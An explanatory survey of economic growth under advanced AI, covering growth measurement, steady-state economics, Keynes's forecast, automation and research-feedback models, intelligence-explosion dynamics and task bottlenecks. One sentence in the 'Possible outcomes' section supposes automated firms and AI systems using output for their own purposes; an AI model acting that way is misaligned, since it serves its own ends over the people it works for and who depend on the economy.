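# Economic growth after the Singularity: abundance, steady states and other economies under advanced AI

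## What growth, abundance and a steady state mean

Economic growth after the Singularity is a subject in both economics and AI research. It concerns what would happen to the world economy once machines can do all, or nearly all, of the work that people do now. Economists, ecologists and AI researchers disagree about whether output would grow many times faster than today, level off, shrink, or keep rising in ways that do little for people.

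The Singularity is the period in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and speeds up its own improvement. *The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar, 2024) traces the idea to a conversation with John von Neumann that his fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled in 1958. I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "Singularity" from 1983. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Full automation is a more demanding condition, in which machines can do every task in production and research, including physical work, more cheaply than people.

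### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and world product is the same measure for the whole planet. Economists correct both for inflation. GDP counts public services, which are not sold, at what they cost to provide, and leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, estimate that GDP would be about twice as large if statisticians valued an hour of domestic work like any other hour of work. GDP also does not measure who receives the output.

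The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises in a year. Growth compounds, so output growing at a constant rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise in that time takes 16.6%. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*), which is growth of 3.7% a year. Explosive growth usually means about 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows 51-fold in 15 years.

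Growth at a constant rate is exponential. Over very long periods, though, the growth rate has itself risen, and Roodman describes this with an equation that goes back to a 1960 paper on population:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. With B at zero, growth is exponential. With B above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and y reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, a term unrelated to machine intelligence. Growth can also accelerate for ever without y reaching infinity, as when the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year. All three kinds of economy in the table start at 100 and initially grow at 3% a year, compounded continuously.

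| Year | Growth rate stays at 3% | Growth rate itself rises 3% a year | Growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 135 | 142 | 143 |
| 20 | 182 | 228 | 250 |
| 30 | 246 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 33 | 269 | 543 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 332 | 1,018 | no value (infinite at year 33.3) |

After ten years the two accelerating paths are almost indistinguishable, so a decade of data may not show whether a singularity lies ahead. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. No physical quantity can be infinite, so any such equation must fail before its date arrives. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, sensibly suggest that an economy might follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something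 else that used to be plentiful runs short.

### What machines can replace

Growth theory starts from a production function, a formula that gives output from capital (machines, buildings and software), labour (hours of human work) and the technology that makes each more productive. Economists usually assume that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If only one doubles, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

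Every bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with ten frames can make at most ten bicycles, however many wheels it has. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between frames and wheels is therefore zero. Between wheels from two rival suppliers, which are interchangeable, it is infinite. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere in between. More precisely, if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they use of it by σ%. Inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. The scarcer input holds output back only when the two are complements.

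A common formula with a constant σ is

Y = [(aK)^ρ + (bL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a and b stand for technology. Suppose capital and labour contribute equally at first, and capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With σ at 0.5, output not quite doubles, and no amount of capital can take it past double. With σ at 1, a limiting case in which the formula becomes a simple product, output rises tenfold. It rises about thirtyfold with σ at 2, and about fiftyfold with perfect substitution.

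In a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at no more than one. People can build machines much faster than the population can grow, and with σ this low, there are soon too few workers to make full use of the extra machines. Lasting growth has therefore needed technology that makes each hour of labour more productive. In the developed world, this productivity has grown by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Models of fast growth through AI mostly depend on σ rising above one.

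### Two meanings of "steady state"

When growth theorists write "steady state", they usually mean an economy that grows forever at a constant rate, such as one that doubles every 35 years. Output and capital rise together, and the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, stays constant. "Balanced growth" is the less confusing name. Roodman objects that the standard models produce balanced growth only because economists build it in, and that constant positive growth almost never occurs once every input, including technology, responds to the size of the economy.

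Ecological economists use "steady state" to mean nearly the opposite, an economy that has stopped getting physically bigger. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's chapter on the "stationary state", published in 1848 in *The Principles of Political Economy*. Earlier economists had also expected the growth of wealth to end, and most of them dreaded it; Adam Smith assumed that ordinary people would then have little to spare. Mill agreed that growth had to end but thought the result would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". He thought that poor countries still needed more production, while rich ones needed a better distribution of wealth and slower population growth. People less absorbed in getting ahead would have more attention for other things, and inventions might shorten the working day, which Mill doubted any had yet done. But he warned that a country that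 fell far behind its neighbours in wealth would put its independence at risk.

The American economist Herman Daly gave the idea its modern definition. A steady-state economy, wrote Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, has a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, and it maintains both at some chosen level with a low throughput. Throughput is the flow of energy and materials into the economy and of waste and heat out of it. Daly counts it as a cost. The benefit is the service that people get from the stock, so the measure of success is

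service / throughput = (service / stock) × (stock / throughput)

Progress can raise either term on the right. A town with 1,000 refrigerators that last ten years must build and scrap 100 of them a year. If they last twenty years, the town can keep the same number by replacing only 50 a year. Better refrigerators would raise the service from the same stock. Daly's steady state thus leaves room for new technology, and also for a move to a higher or lower level of stocks, provided that the change is temporary and stocks then hold steady at the new level. Even throughput need not stay constant, since Daly expected it to rise slowly in the long run as the best ores run out.

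A steady-state economy is defined in physical units, while GDP is measured in money, so GDP could in principle keep rising in such an economy if services improved while material use stayed constant. Daly did not think this refuted the idea, and he suspected that the human stomach and nervous system limit service as well. A recession does not show what a steady-state economy would be like. Daly (2008) compared a growth economy that stops growing to an aeroplane that crashes when it stops moving forward, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter, which is designed to hover.

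### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Abundance means output per person so large that ordinary material wants cost almost nothing to meet. The best-known forecast of it is John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing in a slump, Keynes expected living standards in the "progressive countries" to be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. The economic problem, humanity's struggle for subsistence, would then be solved or nearly so, provided that there were no important wars and no important increase in population. (A world war began within the decade, and world population has since roughly quadrupled.)

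The argument depends on dividing human needs into two kinds. Absolute needs are those people feel whatever their neighbours have, and growth can satisfy them. Relative needs are for being above other people, and growth cannot satisfy them for everyone because the standard rises as others get richer. Keynes thought that absolute needs would soon be met and that people would turn to other things, keeping perhaps three hours of work a day to stay content.

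Keynes's forecast has done well on income. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British GDP per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, with nineteen years of the forecast still to run. The forecast looks poor on hours, since men's paid work fell from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, and a fifteen-hour week implies 780. But Crafts also counted hours over whole lifetimes. A 20-year-old man could expect under five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than they would have risen with a fifteen-hour week and the life expectancy that experts predicted in the 1930s. People took much of their leisure in retirement and worked longer beforehand to pay for it. Some of the time outside paid work went on housework, and pure leisure rose by about 42%, so the lifetime figures only partly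 support Keynes's forecast.

World figures show the same mixture. Output per hour rose about 24-fold between 1800 and 2025, while yearly hours per worker fell from 3,200 to 2,100. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that hours fall by 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity. At that ratio, productivity would have to rise roughly 300-fold for hours to fall from Crafts's 1,840 to 780. They warn against using the estimate so mechanically, since most of the reduction came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and labour parties fought for it.

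### The long record of growth

Constant growth of a few per cent a year is recent. The economist Robin Hanson interprets human history as a series of "growth modes", each with a steady doubling time far shorter than the one before. The figures below come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Industry has two rows because, in Hanson's preferred model, the industrial transition is unfinished and a faster underlying growth rate has yet to emerge.

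| Mode | World product doubles every | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry, observed pace | 15 years | 61 times |
| Industry, underlying pace in the model | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another transition brought a similar jump, the next mode would double world product every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson gave general readers a range of a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, and named machines that can replace human labour as the likeliest cause, because labour is the one input that matters everywhere in the economy. (That range fits the 6.3-year figure. Starting from the observed 15 years, the same jumps give three weeks to three months.)

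This extrapolates from only two transitions, or three if one counts, as Hanson does, the earlier growth of animal brains. World product before 10,000 BC is inferred from just two population estimates. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which matched the record almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7% for the preferred model. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Based on how much the economy grew in earlier modes, the preferred model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both dates passed without one. Hanson wrote in the paper's abstract that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode, which seems about right.

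Others fit different curves to the same history. Roodman sees one smooth acceleration, with B at about 0.55, so that each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by nearly half. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, which Roodman treats as a hint about direction and instability, not as a predicted date. The curve also fits poorly with the record of the United States, where output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than exponentially, with rare increases in the size of the yearly gain around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this across countries and periods. When the yearly gain stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as the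 total rises. History alone cannot settle which curve is right, but on all of these readings the pace of growth has changed substantially before.

### Possible outcomes

In explosive growth, world output rises by about 30% a year or more until some limit stops it. In moderate growth, AI raises annual growth by between a fraction of a percentage point and a few points. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes two scenarios of this kind for 2030, along with an extreme one in which growth reaches 15%. A steady state by necessity occurs when energy, materials or land allow no further expansion. A steady state by choice occurs before those limits are reached, because people decide together that they have enough. In a contraction, output falls because of a catastrophe, a collapse in spending or a deliberate reduction. In growth without human benefit,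 output keeps rising but most people get little of it, because the income goes to a few owners or because automated firms and AI systems use the output for their own purposes.

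## How automating work and research could speed growth

Machines already help build machines, and computers help design computers. People still do an essential part of both jobs, so the supply of human labour limits how fast either process can go. Full automation would remove that limit from two feedback loops. In one, machines build more machines, which adds to the capital stock. In the other, machines do research that makes the whole stock more productive. The loops depend on different conditions, and either could happen without the other.

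### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines become perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek write the production function for this case as

Y = AK + BL

Each machine adds A to yearly output and each worker adds B. If one unit of output is enough to make one machine, then A is also the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. People invest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, so the stock changes by sY − dK. Once machines produce nearly everything, Y is close to AK. Dividing the change by K then gives

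growth rate = sA − d

If A = 1, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a hundred machines produce the equivalent of another hundred in a year. People consume half of that and add the other fifty machines to the stock, while ten wear out, which leaves 140. The economy grows by 40% a year and doubles about every two years, without any new technology. If workers earned 60% of income at the start and their number stayed the same, their share would be below 2% ten years later.

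Growth depends heavily on A. If a machine needs five years to produce its own equivalent (A = 0.2), investment only replaces what wears out and growth is zero. Growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, requires A = 0.8. A has to account for the mines, power stations and chip factories behind each robot as well as its final assembly. The saving rate matters too. At s = 0.2, growth is 10% even with A = 1.

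A is also unlikely to stay constant. While labour is scarce, firms profit most from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines can do everything, it becomes profitable to improve the machines. If A rises by only 2% a year, growth in the example goes from 40% to 51% after ten years and 64% after twenty. Growth accelerates, but without a finite-time singularity.

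This loop can run as long as machines can make capital goods without human help, even if other work still needs people. Suppose that consumer goods still need workers, that σ between capital and labour in those industries is one, and that capital's share there is a third. Capital growing at 40% a year would then raise consumption by about 13% a year. If σ is below one there, growth in consumption still depends on technology that makes workers more productive. The loop also doesn't need a sudden breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines capable of all work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

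An early attempt to put numbers on the change came from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the simplest model, human labour has a weight of 25% in production, computers 2%, and all other capital 50%. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Growth before and after machines can do human jobs is then

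before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months because falling computer prices now affect 27% of production instead of 2%, and because investment can expand inputs that used to depend on the birth rate. If jobs that only people can do keep a 5% weight in production, the doubling time is 27 months.

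Growth speeds up far more in Hanson's variant with "learning by doing", in which technology improves with production experience. Moving 0.9% of production from people to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and after a shift of 1% the model has no steady growth rate. Hanson set this version aside to stay conservative, and its extreme sensitivity is a good reason not to rely on it. The main model also has a weakness, because it assumes that a machine worker costs the same as a computer. Computing has kept getting cheaper at about the pace Hanson assumed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. But a robot also needs motors and metal, and the model doesn't explain why their prices should follow computer prices.

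Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turned the question round and asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be. With technology held constant and figures for the American economy, they found that growth passes 30% a year if a system that does one person's work costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to match the human brain, at 10^15 operations a second, cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is about what Western countries have saved in the past. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produce. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. But they expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold underestimate in a little over eight years.

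### Land and other inputs that nobody can build

Land and natural resources do not multiply with the machines. Trammell and Korinek add them to the model as a fixed factor, meaning an input whose quantity investment cannot raise. Call its share of income m, and suppose for now that this share stays constant. Capital grows as fast as output in the long run, and everything except the fixed factor is capital, so

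output growth = technology growth + (1 − m) × output growth

which rearranges to

output growth = technology growth / m

Today, labour is the main input that investment cannot expand. If capital's share of income is one third, the fixed inputs' share is two thirds, and each 1% of technology growth raises output per person by 1.5%. After full automation, only land and resources are fixed. If their share is 5%, each 1% of technology growth raises output by 20%. Technology growth of 1.3% a year, which now raises output per person by about 2%, would then raise output by about 27%. The fixed supply of land and resources keeps growth from accelerating forever, but growth settles at a constant rate more than ten times today's.

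This growth estimate is sensitive to natural resources' share of income, though. If the share were 10%, growth would be 13% instead of 27%. Trammell and Korinek report that the share is under 5% and not noticeably rising, but that is the share in an economy with few machines relative to its land. If σ between machines and resources is below one, the share rises as machines multiply, which slows growth. For energy, most estimates of σ are well below one over short periods and higher over long ones. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources may eventually hold output back, but they expect a substantial period of acceleration first. How long that acceleration could last depends on the physical limits of energy and heat.

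### Why ideas get harder to find

So far technology has improved at a rate fixed from outside. The standard account of where improvement comes from is a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ / A^β

A is now the level of technology in the whole economy, and R is research effort. The parameter λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have found the easier ones. For technology to grow at a constant rate, research effort has to grow β/λ times as fast as technology.

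The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the American economy. At that ratio, research effort must increase eightfold each time technology doubles to maintain the same rate of progress. Rich countries have kept progress roughly constant for more than a century by employing more and more researchers, but they cannot do this for ever with a stable population.

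If machines do the research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. Better technology raises output, some of the output goes into more machines, and some of those machines do research. To see whether this loop gains strength, write output as Y = A × K^α, where α is capital's share and the human population is constant. Capital grows in line with output, so K rises in proportion to A^(1/(1 − α)). The model has a finite-time singularity if

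λ / (1 − α) > β

With α at one third, doubling technology raises the capital stock 2.8-fold, but the next doubling needs eight times the research effort, so the loop fades. With α at 0.95, which is full automation with a 5% share for land, doubling technology eventually supports about a million times as much capital (2^20), far more than the loop requires. For a λ/β of one third, the loop changes from fading to explosive at an α of about two thirds.

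The table gives (λ/β) / (1 − α) for several estimates that Trammell and Korinek collect. Values above one mean a singularity. The second row allows for the possibility that average ability fell as research expanded and drew in less talented people. AI developers can avoid this decline by copying the best system.

| Field and estimate | λ/β | People still needed in production (α = 1/3) | Production automated (α = 0.95) |
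|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | about 3/5 | 0.9 | 12 |
| AI software | above 1 | above 1.5 | above 20 |
| Computer chips | about 5 | about 7.5 | about 100 |

The upper rows are a better guide to the whole economy than the two lower rows, which measure progress only in chips. The chip industry also benefited from advances made elsewhere, and applying its ratio to the whole economy assumes that better chips are all that research needs. In the upper rows, the deciding factor is whether machines take over production.

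Trammell and Korinek's main conclusion is also that automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not. If λ/β is one third and production still depends on people, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The short-run effect could be much larger. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might not last, but it could speed the development of robots that would automate production.

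### The loop inside AI research

AI research is a special case because the systems it produces can also do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better at AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. Earlier technologies had similar loops. For example, better chips make better tools for designing chips. AI differs because it could take over a growing share of the research from people.

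The number of virtual researchers depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and how efficiently the software uses them. Making more chips requires factories, but more efficient software can run on existing chips almost at once, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. If the stock of chips is held constant, the condition for a singularity is that λ/β exceeds one.

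Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that AI software probably meets this condition. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, and the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than that. On this account, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months, even without new chips. Forethought also considers two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

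The need for chips also raises a serious objection to the historical estimate. As the number of AI researchers grew, so did the computing power available for their experiments. If much of the progress came from those experiments, comparing software gains with the number of researchers overstates how productive research was. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing, which shortages of power or capital may slow.

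Other feedback loops might compensate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each sector can raise the productivity of research in others. Better software speeds chip design, for example, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

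Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves alone can therefore sustain each other. Suppose spending on chips is constant, and λ/β is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chip design. Either loop alone would fade. But if machines do the research in both fields, doubling research effort eventually makes software 2^0.6 times as efficient and chips 2^0.5 times as fast. Together these multiply research effort by 2^1.1, which is more than double, so growth accelerates. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research in other sectors. The result holds even with bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast from today.

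AI software might also improve rapidly without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that matter for most work. An AI system could become very good at making training cheaper without becoming much better at running a hospital. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field, from cancer drugs to software design, depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks in the other tasks are.

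### How quickly the loop can turn

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds, using each system to help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If no round can be shorter than some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is finite on every date. A singularity requires rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length is finite. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computer speeds double in two years, and the researchers who design the computers run on them. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings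 fit into four years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but there is no singularity because their total length has no limit.

Ord concludes that the default expectation should be growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. For example, if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would still be finite at every date.

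Real generation times vary widely. An AI system can rewrite its software tools in seconds, training a new model takes months, and developing the successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord suspects that the quick loops would soon run out of improvements if the slow ones did not improve too. Growth could then plausibly start at a steady human speed, accelerate as machines take over the research, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained growth towards a singularity a strong assumption. They expect some friction to slow growth and produce an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin.

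Explosive economic growth is possible without a singularity. Factories that build more factories also need time to do so, but the evidence is fairly encouraging for fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers reduced growth only slightly in their model. The closest precedent they cite is China, which has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, with AI helping to build.

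### When more researchers stop helping

In Jones's research equation, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress if λ is constant. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements in sequence.

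Trammell therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, the tools that let many researchers divide up a problem and combine their results. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Useful research effort is limited by this technology or by the number of researchers, whichever is scarcer. If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If they improve no faster than technology in general, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

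Past data on λ/β cannot distinguish these cases, since researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to employ them. AI researchers have some advantages over people in working together, because they can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share every experiment log. But they also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. One could test this directly by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and observing when extra agents start to duplicate work. Very little research of this kind exists, but Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation greatly in many fields.

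Some older growth theories have a stricter limit, in which progress approaches a maximum speed however many researchers there are. The figures from Bloom and colleagues do not rule this out, because they determine only the ratio λ/β, and λ and β could both be close to zero. Ideas would then not be getting much harder to find, but extra researchers would barely help. Research may also need information that only real economic activity can generate, in which case a million virtual scientists would have to wait for data from factories, clinics and customers.

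Another objection is that companies need research to be profitable. A better product earns money only until a rival overtakes it. If that happened every week, the research would never pay for itself, so companies would cut back until innovations were far enough apart to be profitable. In many models of this process, which economists call creative destruction, capital is already the only input to research, and growth still does not explode. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe a case in which partial automation even slows growth. Innovation in their model takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that a company earns by succeeding at the other stage, so companies invest less in that stage.

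This objection assumes that private companies pay for research in the hope of a temporary monopoly. It is weaker where a government pays, or where one company expects to own the whole series of improvements. Trammell also notes that AI researchers will presumably not leave to found competitors, and in some growth models this would speed up progress considerably. More importantly, limits on research do not stop machines from building machines. If technology improves at a constant rate and machines can do all production, growth still accelerates, unless land or another fixed factor holds it to a constant rate.

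### Weighing the arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu's review is the broadest assessment of all this. It adds a third argument to the research loop and the falling cost of AI workers, and this one needs only a single burst of automation. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and performs them almost without limit, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Spread over 17 years, that is growth of about 31% a year. The argument is weaker than the other two because the world might not have enough chips and robots to make the automated tasks so plentiful, and because the tasks left to people may limit output more than the argument assumes.

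Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and rate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because that would need lasting cooperation among countries with strong reasons to defect. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This single historical example is weak evidence, particularly since, as they acknowledge, advanced AI currently needs very large and visible data centres.

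Erdil and Besiroglu find slow automation one of the more compelling objections. If some tasks, such as general physical work, need vastly more computing power or data than others, the gains could be spread over many decades. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12% a year. They think the delay could plausibly last 30 to 40 years at most. Over 35 years, the same rise averages 30% a year, which is right at the threshold, so this objection is closer to succeeding than their rating of "unlikely" suggests.

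They also rate fixed inputs, the difficulty of making AI reliable, and errors in measuring GDP as unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and unexpectedly hard research as very unlikely to prevent it. Overall, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson had given 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both figures are personal judgements, and the ratings behind the later one are hard to combine because several objections depend on the same unknown value of σ. The review does establish that critics of explosive growth need to quantify their objections, because the objection that output will eventually hit some limit has little force until someone estimates how far away the limit is.

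### Signs that a loop has started

If machines were about to drive growth by themselves, economic statistics might show it. The economist William Nordhaus devised a set of tests for an approaching economic singularity and published the results in 2021. Trammell and Korinek summarise them:

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour become substitutes (σ above one) | They are still complements |
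| Economic growth speeds up | It is not rising |
| Information technology makes up a rapidly rising share of capital | There is no such surge |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Any rise is modest, and other causes easily explain it |

One of the two has since extended the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusions. The extension also covered the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where a loop of machines building machines should first appear, and found little sign of one.

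These tests are good evidence that production was not close to running without people in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the research loop. An acceleration that began inside AI companies could progress far before it changed national statistics, and Trammell and Korinek note that theories of this kind predict that economic data would give very little warning.

Cunningham and colleagues look for this feedback loop in AI research, where it would begin. In their model, AI progress is self-sustaining if it accelerates without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this. Better algorithms have to make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems have to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results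 of many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

By this estimate, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. Both percentages are rough, and the gain per point has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that AI progress will cross the threshold soon. AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow the uncertainty, including how fast algorithms are improving, how research budgets are split between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. Ord would add generation times to this list, and suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report them.

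## How tasks left to people slow growth

Even if AI research became self-sustaining, people would still do much of the economy's other work for a time, and that work would limit how much improvements in AI could raise output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny and the steam engine to computer chips. For most of the twentieth century, machines took over one task after another while growth stayed roughly constant, which gives some reason for caution about forecasts of explosive growth. Much of the dispute over those forecasts concerns why growth stayed constant and whether AI would be different.

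### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that caps total output no matter how plentiful everything else becomes. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives computers as an example. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test.

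The arithmetic is the same as for capital and labour, applied to tasks. Suppose that an economy has four equally important tasks, that y₁ to y₄ are the amounts of each, and that σ between them is 0.5. Total output is then

Y = 4 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + 1/y₃ + 1/y₄)

With every task at 1, Y is also 1. If machines raise three of the tasks a hundredfold, the sum in brackets falls from 4 to 1.03, and Y rises to 3.9. If machines raise those three without limit, their terms shrink toward zero, and Y approaches 4 but can't exceed it. Output then depends only on the fourth task, and doubling that task doubles Y. With σ at 2, the hundredfold rise in three tasks would have raised Y sixtyfold, and an unlimited rise would have made it infinite.

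Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula for the ceiling:

highest possible output / output today = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on the tasks in question. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If machines could supply unlimited amounts of everything that software does now, and σ were 0.5, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The table gives the same calculation for larger parts of the economy.

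| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software does now (2% of GDP) | 1.009 times today's output | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all human work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The bottom row shows how much depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for σ between capital and labour, but σ between tasks should be lower, because firms can respond to expensive labour not only by using more of what machines already make but also by handing whole tasks to machines, and the capital-labour estimates include both responses. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% in the dot-com boom to 3.0%, although computing power has multiplied many times over.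 Computing has become cheaper faster than people have found uses for it, as one would expect with σ below one. But most of those data predate the AI boom, and Korinek and colleagues, who use 0.5, note that estimates of σ between tasks range from below one to above one.

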